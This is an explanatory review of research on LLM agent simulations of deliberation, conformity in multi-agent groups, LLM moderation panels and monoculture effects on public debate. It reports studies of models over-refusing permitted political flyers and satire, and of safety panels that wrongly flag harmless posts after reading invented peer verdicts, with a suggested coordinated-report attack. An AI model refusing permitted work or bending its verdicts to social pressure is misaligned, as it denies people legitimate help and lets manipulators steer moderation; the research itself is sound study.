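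The index rewards consistency but does not require variety, so five identical participants would get a perfect score before anyone spoke, with correlations of 1 on everything and no gaps. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately, as the average distance between participants' sets of answers.

### How the simulated assemblies compared

Flechtner ran 1,980 simulations with five agents each, using 11 combinations of models and 12 assembly topics, including climate policy, health care and the future of a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. In a third of the runs, which served as a control, the agents only answered the survey twice. In another third, they received a basic instruction to deliberate. In the rest, they received a longer one that asked them to respect one another, give reasons, consider the common good and avoid premature consensus.

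| | Simulated groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |
| Gain in the index | 0.029 | 0.099 |

Software assigns the quality score, and the score for human participants comes from Europolis, a real European deliberative poll. The agents were seldom rude or sarcastic, and they seldom defended incompatible positions. Flechtner describes them as acknowledging one another and developing different parts of a view they already shared.

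The gain of 0.029 came with the longer instruction. With the basic one, the gain was smaller and could have been zero. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference paper about the same runs, calls the 0.029 small but reliable, but notes that the effects do not hold up once the analysis corrects for testing many topics. The Fremantle bridge alone had a gain of about 0.24. If all 12 topics count equally, the other 11 averaged about 0.01. The index fell on Swiss health-care reform and on begging in Uppsala, so the agents did worst on the topics where values were most disputed.

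The human gain is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.026 to 0.196, just includes the simulated figure. Identical agents already have a perfect index, so groups that start out alike may have little room to improve. The difference in gains is therefore weaker evidence against the simulations than the difference in diversity.

Flechtner also emphasises that people's views moved closer together during deliberation while the agents' views moved slightly apart. But the agents' views were still far more alike at the end, with a distance of less than 7, compared with 17.6 for the people. *Beyond Polarization*, however, reports that in groups that deliberated, people's views converged on some issues and diverged on others.

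### Whether identical prompts explain the sameness

The low diversity could result from the design. In nine of the 11 combinations, all five agents ran on the same model or the same version of it, and the survey prompt did not describe who they were. Flechtner also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Five copies of a model given identical instructions and almost no randomness will give similar answers.

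This objection largely rules out 6.5 as an estimate of how much diversity models can simulate, but it does not show that a better setup would solve the problem. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, half the human figure. The Korean personas gave matching answers about ten times as often as real people did, even though each persona had a different life story.

Making a model's output more random has not been enough either. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found the same limitation outside politics, using a test in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. None of the 34 models tested, alone or combined, reproduced the full range of human performance.

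Flechtner tried to create diversity among agents in a pilot of 60 deliberations, with three topics and two models. He sorted the real participants on each topic into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A model turned each cluster's most distinctive opinions into a profile, and each of the five agents received one profile. Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level of 18.8, so prompts can make agents disagree.

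The disagreement did not lead to the changes seen in human groups. The index fell by 0.058, which could be due to chance. Agreement about the considerations rose by 0.066 among agents, compared with 0.077 among people on the same topics. The agents' agreement about policies did not change, while people's rose by 0.104. Flechtner interprets this as the agents adjusting their values to fit their policy preferences.

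A simpler explanation for the lack of movement on policies is that each agent was instructed to hold its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", which discourages it from changing its mind. That would not explain why the agents' ratings of the considerations converged. Sixty runs on three topics are also too few to settle the matter.

The pilot gave some small groups far too much weight. On Australian energy policy, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 participants, and each cluster received one agent. Five people therefore determined three of the five seats, while the other 24 shared two. This may be a good way to ensure that a discussion includes unusual opinions, but the final vote would not show how common those opinions are. The method also required answers from real participants, which a simulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

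### Finding arguments for people to examine

Jang and colleagues and Flechtner both leave room for a more modest use, in which a simulation could produce arguments for people to examine without anyone treating the agents' votes as a forecast. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) similarly describes simulated debates as an inexpensive way to explore possible arguments before involving real participants. An assembly's organisers might use one to check whether their briefing omits an important objection, or a participant might ask for considerations they had not yet weighed.

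The Korean debates are somewhat encouraging. GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and 76 percent of them gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues could not test whether these were the reasons that matter to Koreans, because the surveys recorded opinions but not arguments.

A fair test would count how many of the rare arguments raised in a real assembly also appear in a model's list. The assembly would have to be absent from the model's training data. The result of the nuclear poll was in the training data of all six models, and the arguments made there may have been too.

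Organisers may not need a debate to generate arguments, since agents that never heard one another justified their positions just as well. They may not need demographic personas either. When Wang and colleagues tested ways to get a wide range of answers from a model, random personal details, such as owning a cat called George, worked at least as well as race, gender or age. The random details also avoided the stereotypes that group labels produced. For example, GPT-4 opened its answers with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman.

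Some proposed systems have a model speak in a deliberation for people who are absent. If the model repeats what outsiders imagine about a group, participants may believe they have heard from its members and stop looking for them. For example, a simulated wheelchair user could suggest to a council that a new bus lane might block access to a stop, but someone would still have to ask people who use wheelchairs whether it does and what the model missed.

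## How groups of agents drift towards the majority

Agents that read each other's messages often shift their stated positions towards those of the majority or a more prominent agent, which researchers call conformity. Jang and colleagues found that an agent's position can change even when it reads no messages from other agents, so researchers also have to run the same agents alone to measure conformity.

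Conformity during discussion can change a group's decision. If eight agents want to remove a post and two want to keep it, a vote before they talk records two dissenters, but a vote afterwards may be unanimous.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of social influence that researchers now apply to groups of language models. Each opinion is a number, and an agent's next opinion mixes its own starting opinion with the average of the opinions it hears:

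x_i(t+1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ_j w_ij × x_j(t)

Here x_i(0) is agent i's starting opinion, and λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives it. The share of attention that agent i gives to agent j is w_ij, and each agent's shares add up to 1.

In this model, a large group has more influence because it supplies more of the opinions in the average. A capable agent has more influence if the others give it a larger share of their attention. When agents speak in turn, an early speaker's opinion enters more of the averages than a late speaker's.

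Suppose ten agents judge a post. Eight start at −1 (remove) and two at +1 (keep), and each agent weighs all ten views equally, including its own. The average is (8 × (−1) + 2 × 1) / 10 = −0.6. If the agents have no attachment to their starting views (λ = 0), all ten move to −0.6 and stay there. If they keep half their weight on their starting views (λ = 0.5), the two dissenters settle at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2, and the other eight settle at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.8.

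The group's average stays at −0.6 throughout, so reporting only the average would show no skew. But when agents give half weight to their starting views, the dissenters move four times as far as the majority. The dissenters stay on their own side of zero only if λ, the weight on starting views, is above 0.375. If λ is lower, all ten agents vote with the majority after the discussion.

How firmly agents hold their views depends on the language model behind them. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, and compared the results with several formulas for how opinions change. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents stay partly attached to their initial opinions, best described three of the six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol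 and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5. Formulas that pull all agents towards one fixed position or towards the extremes fitted two others better.

The researchers also gave five agents firm personas in favour of subsidies and five against. When the agents only answered a questionnaire each round, every one kept to its side in all five models tested. When they discussed the question, all the GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3.7-Flash agents still did, but only 90 percent of GPT-5.6-sol agents and 60 percent of Claude-Opus-5 agents did. The last two figures each come from three runs of ten agents. They may also overstate the effect of hearing others, because the agents that only answered the questionnaire wrote no statements, and writing alone shifted the agents' positions in the Korean debates.

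### Larger and more capable sides

*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of agents' numbers and capability in 2,600 simulated debates on topics including basic income, immigration and the death penalty. One side argued for a proposition and the other against it. After each of three rounds, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the more persuasive side.

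The researchers varied the number of debaters and used larger or smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, treating size as a stand-in for capability. GPT-4o leaned towards one side on some topics before any debate, so they ran each arrangement in both directions. The table shows the average of the two.

| Side with the advantage | Rounds in which the neutral agent chose it |
|---|---|
| Two larger models against one larger model | 62% |
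| Two smaller models against one smaller model | 65% |
| One larger model against one smaller model | 67% |
| Two larger models against one smaller model | 79% |
| One larger model against two smaller models | 62% |

A single capable debater therefore usually beat two weaker ones. In a further 600 debates, with up to eight debaters against one, the neutral agent supported the larger side more as that side grew. Its support rose steadily when the debaters ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, but the trend was weaker with the more capable GPT-4o-mini.

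Some of this may be reasonable, because the neutral agent had to judge persuasiveness. Two debaters can make more arguments than one, and a better model can make better arguments. The experiment does not separate the effect of having more debaters from the effect of what the extra debaters wrote. But in an online discussion, the number and quality of agents on a side may depend on who can pay for them rather than on how many people hold the view.

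Debaters could also end a debate by declaring complete agreement with their opponents. Some agents on the smaller or weaker side did so, which Choi and colleagues compare to people falling silent.

### Early ratings and the spiral of silence

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory in 1974 that she called the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who believe their view is unpopular stop voicing it because they fear isolation. The view then seems even rarer, and more of the people who hold it fall silent.

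Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar pattern in a task with no fear of isolation. One hundred agents rated a film from 1 to 10, one after another. The films came out after 12 January 2025, so that the models would not know their reception. In some runs, each agent saw the average of all earlier ratings. In some, each agent had its own persona, with an occupation and interests. The researchers tested all four combinations:

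| | No persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier ratings shown | Nearly identical, positive ratings | Varied ratings with no trend |
| Average of earlier ratings shown | Ratings fixed from the start | Early disagreement, then a growing majority |

The results resembled a spiral only when agents had personas and also saw earlier ratings. The agents disagreed at first, one side gained a small lead, and that side's share then grew as later agents saw the average rating.

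Without personas, the early ratings determined the later ones. GPT-4o-mini's agents almost immediately settled on a positive view of one film and a negative view of another, and didn't change course. Agents that saw no average gave positive ratings by default, so seeing the average probably caused the negative view. The first rating makes up all of the average the second agent sees, half of what the third sees and a third of what the fourth sees. Each sequence also began with ten random ratings, so chance could determine whether the agents settled on a positive or negative view.

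The evidence that the majority grows is weaker than the description suggests. One of the study's two measures of a trend was also near its maximum in runs where the ratings never changed, so a high value alone is not enough to show a spiral. The other measure does distinguish a trend from unchanging ratings, but for GPT-4o-mini it only tended to be positive.

Every agent had to give a rating, so the experiment could not test whether agents with an unpopular opinion would choose to stay silent. It does show that later agents express the minority view less often, which is one part of Noelle-Neumann's theory.

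### When a minority gains ground

A minority that never changes its position can pull the others towards it. In the earlier example, suppose the two agents at +1 stay there. If the other eight give no weight to their starting view, they close a fifth of the remaining distance to +1 each round and eventually join the two. If they give half their weight to their starting view, they settle at about −0.67 instead of −0.8.

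Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested this with 50 agents running on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Opinions ran from −2 to +2. Most agents started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one step per round. Up to ten others stayed at +2 and wrote new arguments for that position in each of the ten rounds. The researchers repeated each setting 15 times and also ran the Friedkin-Johnsen model with the same numbers, with the movable agents giving half weight to their starting views. The table shows how far the movable agents moved on average.

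| Agents fixed at +2 | Friedkin-Johnsen | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 10 of 50 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On AI regulation, the agents hardly moved without a fixed minority, so the minority caused most of the shift of 1.49. On the other three topics, the agents moved considerably towards the minority's position even without a fixed minority. Subtracting that movement leaves an effect of about 1.1 to 1.2 for ten fixed agents. Two fixed agents had no clear effect on the other agents' positions on climate.

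Berjawi and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies a minority's influence more than the classical model predicts. But that comparison depends on giving agents' starting views half the weight in the model. With no attachment to starting views, the Friedkin-Johnsen model would eventually bring everyone to +2, further than Llama's agents went. The fixed agents also always argued for the side that Llama drifted towards on three of the topics. A minority arguing for the other side might have had much less influence.

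A minority can also gain because of who meets whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, 100 agents argued in pairs about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. When agents met only the opposite camp, agreement spread from a tenth of them. In that arrangement, the 90 agents who disagreed heard arguments only from the ten who agreed.

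Contact alone was not always enough to shift opinions. Google's Gemma 3 barely moved in the same networks in which Llama 3.2 shifted towards agreement. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions when the researchers told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Even then, a minority of ten agents spread its view widely only when agents interacted solely with the opposing camp. With the same information, Llama's minority of ten prevailed in every network except the one in which agents interacted only with their own camp.

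The minority always held the "agree" position, so these results do not separate the influence of a minority from a model's tendency to agree. The study also used only one network for each level of contact between camps, and its rules moved agents further apart when one rejected the other's argument.

Across these experiments, dissenters tend to lose influence when they change their views as readily as everyone else and hear mostly from the majority. They can gain influence when they hold their position while others change theirs, when the others hear from them unusually often, or when the underlying model already leans towards their view. A small group with the same share of the agents can therefore have too little influence in one simulation and too much in another.

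### Why groups can become one-sided

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of language models that start evenly split on a question often end up together on one side, whereas averaging their positions should bring them towards the middle. Each group had 25 agents, 12 on each side and one neutral, who discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the general direction of politics for ten rounds. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) played the agents, and a different model read each agent's position from its text.

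The researchers paired each discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. They measured the variance of opinion, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Variance fell by 44 percent on average in the solo runs, but by 70 to 86 percent in the discussions, depending on which agents could read each other's replies. In 98 of 108 discussions, the final variance was smaller than in the matching solo run. In 53 discussions, every agent that still held a position was on the same side.

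Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a model that can produce this outcome, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Its agents choose between two options, A and B, and do not average. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. In the simplest version, the next value of m is:

m(t+1) = tanh((J × m(t) + h) / T)

J is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own lean towards A, and T is the randomness of its answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

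Suppose the model has no lean (h = 0) and 55 percent of agents choose A, so m is 0.1. If J is twice as large as T, the share choosing A rises to 60, 69, 82, 93 and 97 percent over the next five rounds. If J is half as large as T, the majority shrinks to 52.5 percent after one round and then disappears. The threshold is J = T, above which even a slight lean in the model can grow into near-unanimity. In small groups, chance makes this threshold less sharp.

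Okawa varied T through the models' temperature setting. At low temperatures, groups settled on a shared bias within one or two rounds. Some tasks had no right answer, such as choosing between two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a management job. In a more practical task, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low temperatures, the group came to favour GPT-3.5's answers, and its verdicts matched human judgements less often.

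### Private anchors and other remedies

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of slowing the loss of variety by changing the agents' prompts. In one, called Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply that nobody else sees and a public reply that its neighbours read. The software calculates a reference position, the anchor, from the agent's private position y and the average public position q of its neighbours:

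anchor = α × y + (1 − α) × q

The self-trust value α lies between 0.75 and 0.95. If an agent's private position is +1 and its neighbours average −0.6, the anchor is 0.92 at the highest self-trust and 0.60 at the lowest. The anchor can move as the agent's private position changes, unlike the starting opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

The software sets self-trust (α) to its maximum in the second round and whenever at least two neighbours, and at least a quarter of all neighbours, have moved the same way without giving a reason. At other times, it asks the agent for two private replies and raises α if they agree and the agent reports high confidence. A second model then compares the agent's next private reply with the anchor. The software updates the anchor if the agent has moved and given a reason, but not if it has only followed the group. The agent never sees the anchor, but its public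 prompt states α as a percentage and instructs it to rely on its own view.

Of the other two methods, role grounding makes each agent begin with a concern from its own role, such as a nurse's, and tells it not to treat agreement as a reason. Order-balanced debate hides names, merges nearly identical arguments, and brings back arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time, and changes its position only if both answers move it in the same direction. An agent that has stopped changing must also answer a devil's advocate.

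| | No remedy | Private Anchor (public replies) | Role grounding | Order-balanced debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance after ten rounds (0.573 at the start) | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.226 |
| Average round by which variance had halved, if it did | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Discussions in which variance halved, of 108 | 105 | 89 | 84 | 91 |

All three remedies delayed the loss by about one round and prevented it in only a few more discussions. With Private Anchor, the delay appeared only in the agents' public replies. Their private replies lost half their variance as early as the replies in discussions without any remedy.

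Private Anchor also needs many more model calls, with four per agent in the second round and five in each later round. A discussion among 25 agents over ten rounds therefore takes 1,125 calls instead of 250. Role grounding needs no extra calls and kept about as much variety, so the experiment gives little reason to use Private Anchor instead. Order-balanced debate kept significantly more variety than Private Anchor, but both methods steer opinions with the same model that measured them, which may make both results look better than they are.

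Asking for opinions before any discussion is simpler. By the second round, the groups had already lost 62 to 69 percent of the variance they would lose in total. Fadel and colleagues recommend that agents serving as independent checks answer before reading one another's answers, and that later rounds supply arguments rather than votes.

Mixing models weakens the shared bias somewhat. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, while nudging them towards one symbol or the other. The final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Letting each agent see fewer of the others also weakened the bias, as did giving the agents different temperatures. Different temperatures also made the verdicts in the judging task more accurate.

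### Panels that vote on posts

A platform could ask several agents whether a post breaks its rules and follow the majority. The argument for this depends on the agents making mistakes independently. Suppose six agents each wrongly flag 20 percent of harmless posts, and the platform acts when at least four flag a post. If their mistakes are independent, the panel wrongly flags 1.7 percent of harmless posts. But if something raises each agent's rate to 80 percent, the panel wrongly flags 90 percent.

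Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how social pressure affects six older open models, most of them small. The models judged items from six collections as safe or unsafe. The items included questions to chatbots, dialogues and descriptions of everyday actions. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message in which six invented peers either gave the wrong answer or abstained.

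| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers call the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was "What's the best way to gut a fish?" All six models labelled it safe on their own and unsafe after reading the message. A single peer giving the wrong answer raised the rate of such switches by about 12 percentage points.

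The models followed the invented peers 75 percent of the time when pushed towards "unsafe", but only 17 percent when pushed towards "safe". When the peers called harmful items safe, the share of those items that the panel missed rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent. Social pressure therefore mainly made these panels remove too much.

Drawing the panel's members from five model families did not protect it when all of them read the same misleading message. Even their private votes were not fully independent, because some items were hard for several models at once. If the models had made unrelated mistakes when judging alone, the panel would have wrongly flagged 8.6 percent of harmless items instead of 21.6 percent.

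The experiment does not establish how real panels would behave, because the peers' answers were fixed text and the panel members never read one another's reasoning. Hu and Qu also found large differences among commercial models. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that votes cast after reading a shared verdict can be worse than votes cast privately.

Private votes can also show which posts people are likely to dispute. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents vote separately on whether to keep or remove 1,000 social media comments. All five ran on GPT-5.4-Nano, but each had instructions to emphasise something different: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Software then measured how similar their written reasons were.

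The researchers were most interested in posts on which agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, because the agents seemed to understand these posts in the same way but weigh them differently. A signal that combined votes and reasons had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human labellers, compared with 0.34 for the split in votes alone, so it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in human disagreement. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses the same kind of panel and proposes sending posts with similar reasons but different verdicts to a person, unless another rule, such as a legal requirement, takes priority.

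Platforms may face two further risks, which are plausible but untested. An earlier model's verdict or a count of user reports might influence a panel as Hu and Qu's invented peers did. If so, an organised group could get permitted posts removed by reporting them together. A panel that debates before voting might also drift towards one agent whose instructions forbid it to change its position, as the agents that could change theirs did in Berjawi and colleagues' experiment. A platform could check for both problems by having the panel vote privately on a sample of posts, then vote again after seeing the verdict or report count, or after debating.

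Private voting keeps minority views on record, but the majority still decides. Suppose one agent in five recognises a slur as reclaimed and the other four vote to remove the post. In Wawer and Chudziak's scheme, four votes out of five count as agreement, so only a three-to-two split can mark a post as disputed. To catch this post, a platform would also have to send four-to-one splits to people and pay for the extra reviews.

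## What skewed moderation and simulation could do to public debate

A wrongly removed post or a lopsided summary changes public debate only if people respond to it, or if the same mistake recurs elsewhere. The table lists four ways this could happen and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Route | How debate would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | People whose posts come down post less or change their wording | Observed in people, but not for wrongful removals specifically |
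| Shared error | Many platforms remove the same permitted posts | Observed only in simulation |
| False consensus | Officials or citizens treat a summary or simulation as public opinion and act on it | Argued |
| Feedback | Text shaped by models becomes later input or training data | Argued, with some evidence from people who write code |

### Posting less after a removal

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined what Reddit users did after moderators took down their posts. They linked 11.8 million moderation notices to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025, and compared how much each person posted before and after. From the change they calculated a self-censorship score between 0 and 1:

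score = 1 / (1 + exp(1.443 × (x + 1.846)))

Here x is the logarithm of the ratio of posts after the removal to posts before it, counting the removed post. Someone whose posting falls by about 84 percent scores 0.5, and someone whose posting stays the same scores 0.065. The average score was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for bad formatting.

People withdrew least when the notice came from a bot. Compared with bot notices, withdrawal scores were 0.072 higher after a notice from an individual moderator and 0.085 higher after one from a shared "mod team" account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated notice less personally. If so, replacing human moderators with software could reduce self-censorship. But the researchers identified bots by usernames containing "bot" or "auto", and 55 percent of the bots' notices concerned matters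 such as new or unverified accounts. Many of these bots probably applied fixed rules rather than using a language model.

The study compares moderated users with one another, not with similar users whose posts stayed up, so it cannot show how much of the decline the removals caused. It also does not separate wrongful removals from justified ones.

A Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. According to Grüning and Katsaros's *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), Facebook removed some comments and notified the people who wrote them, but hid others without telling anyone. Removal made people less likely to post similar comments, while hiding had no significant effect. Someone who loses a post containing a reclaimed slur might likewise stop using the word, even though the rules permit it. Zhou and colleagues also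 cite research in which moderation led people to adopt coded language.

Grüning and Katsaros ran two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the second, software hid posts that Perspective scored at 0.70 or more for toxicity, but only from half of the participants. That half saw 95 percent fewer offensive posts, yet did not visit, read or write measurably more or less than the others. The researchers found no sign in either trial that filtering encourages quieter people to speak, a benefit platforms often cite in its defence. The trials reveal little about how hiding posts affects the people who write them, because the researchers randomly assigned readers, and the other half could still see each hidden post.

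Small effects could add up for a group that a moderator often misjudges. In the invented table at the start, speakers of a minority dialect wrote 1,000 of the 9,700 permitted posts but received 110 of the 200 wrongful flags. Suppose each post has a different author, one in ten wrongly flagged authors stops posting, and this happens 20 times. The dialect's share of permitted posts would fall from 10.3 to 8.6 percent.

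### The same mistake on every platform

Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 5 percent of a certain kind of post. If their mistakes are independent, about 23 percent of these posts disappear from at least one platform, but all five remove the same post only about 3 times in 10 million (0.05⁵). If the platforms share one model and one set of rules, 5 percent of the posts disappear from all five, although the total number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases.

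Even if only half of each platform's mistakes are common to all five and the rest are independent, all five platforms still remove 2.5 percent of the posts.

Researchers call reliance on a single model "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each institution yet leave society worse off, because the institutions all fail on the same cases. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how often systems built from shared components reject the same people.

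Using different models helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Errors may therefore become more alike as models improve.

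Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Twenty models scored real CVs, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If every employer used the same model, the figure would be 75 percent, because all of them would interview the same quarter. Some of these rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuited to the job.

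Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not shut more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people stay jobless whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm whose first choice is taken hires its next choice. They concede that this reasoning fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Moderation is closer to that case, since a platform does not restore one post because it has removed another. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single algorithm, and this point applies better to moderation.

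Platforms would rarely make all the same mistakes, because their rules differ and models still classify some posts differently. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that older toxicity models gave conflicting labels even to posts that human labellers all agreed on. Majumdar and colleagues tested two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on Bluesky posts. The two usually gave the same label, but Gemma labelled some posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. Models from the same company can differ too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 1.2 percent. The 5 percent in the example is therefore the worst case, and none of these studies followed the same post across several platforms.

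### Mistaking a summary for the public

A false consensus can affect policy only if a summary or simulation misrepresents the public and someone believes it and acts on it. Researchers have measured the misrepresentation in summaries that represented some people less well than others, and in Korean personas that agreed almost unanimously on questions that divide real Koreans. The claim that people would believe these results and act on them rests mostly on argument. For example, Geist complained that Canada's consultation report overstated agreement, but that does not show that a better report would have changed a minister's decision.

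Some evidence suggests that beliefs about other people's opinions affect behaviour. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that correcting this mistake increases support for democratic norms. Skew could therefore do harm by distorting those beliefs. A summary that hides disagreement might convince dissenters that they are alone, and Noelle-Neumann expected people who believe this to fall silent. A simulation that exaggerates the differences between groups might make opponents seem more hostile than they are.

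An official could also deliberately misuse a simulation. A one-sentence reminder in the prompt stopped most of the Korean agents from changing sides, so someone who wanted a particular result could run several versions and publish the one that produced it.

Lazar and Manuali object to replacing democratic procedures with language models, even accurate ones. They argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need a fair and transparent way to settle disputes, and that parts of the democratic process have value apart from the decisions they produce.

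### When models learn from text that models shaped

Suppose 30 percent of people hold a view, and a model trained on everyone's writing slightly favours the majority view, multiplying its odds by 1.2. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the minority view falls to 15 percent after five rounds and 6 percent after ten. If half of the training text in each round is new writing by people, the minority view settles at about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a steady supply of independent human writing matters.

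That supply would protect minority views less if people's own writing became more alike. The closest evidence comes from computer code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied entries to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, and concluded that AI assistants appear to be standardising the style and details of code while leaving programmers' general approaches diverse. For example, 42 became a much more common choice of "random seed", an arbitrary starting number. Its explanation is that choices converge only when people leave them to the model.

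The effect on prose may be different. If the same explanation holds, someone who asks a model to polish a complaint about a bus lane keeps the complaint but may lose their own wording, while someone who asks the model what to complain about may also lose the complaint they would have made. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do. That finding is about what models write on their own, and people can edit or reject what a model suggests.

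A model can also influence public writing by refusing to help. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models from six companies by asking for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones.

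The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so local law did not require the refusals. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training text, later tuning or deliberate restrictions. It collected 13,524 responses in total, but they concerned only ten places, which the Board had selected.

This evidence comes from tests of the models behind chatbots, run through developer access, not from tests of moderators. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the King of Thailand might still leave one up when applying a platform's rules. But if many people draft political material with the same few models, those refusals could make some criticism rarer even before moderation.

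### Why a simulated network is weak evidence

Researchers can simulate a whole platform to study effects that would be hard to isolate on a real one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to run 500 agents with personas based on respondents to an American election survey. The agents could post about news stories, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. Across five runs, the top 10 percent of agents gained about 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and 10 percent of posts received 90 percent of reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in follower counts.

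The simulation used a simple recommendation algorithm, although Larooij and Törnberg conclude that attention can become this concentrated without one. Half of each agent's ten-post feed came from accounts it did not follow, and the software favoured much-reposted posts when choosing them. When the researchers showed those posts in chronological order instead, the most-followed agent had 56 followers on average, down from 203. Inequality in followers, measured from 0 (everyone has the same number) to 1 (one agent has them all), fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Attention was still far from equal, so the algorithm explains only part of the concentration.

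Fixing one problem sometimes worsened another. Ordering posts by time strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Favouring posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning weakened that link but concentrated attention slightly more.

The simulated platform had no moderator, so it cannot show what skewed moderation would do, but it suggests that the effect would depend on whose posts the moderator removed. If most posts get no reposts, wrongly removing one from a prominent member of a minority could matter more than removing hundreds of other posts.

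Results like these can also depend on details that seem trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Writing the same persona as a paragraph, a list or a table shifted the cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. In a simulated social network, polarisation changed with how often like-minded agents were connected and which agents had the most connections.

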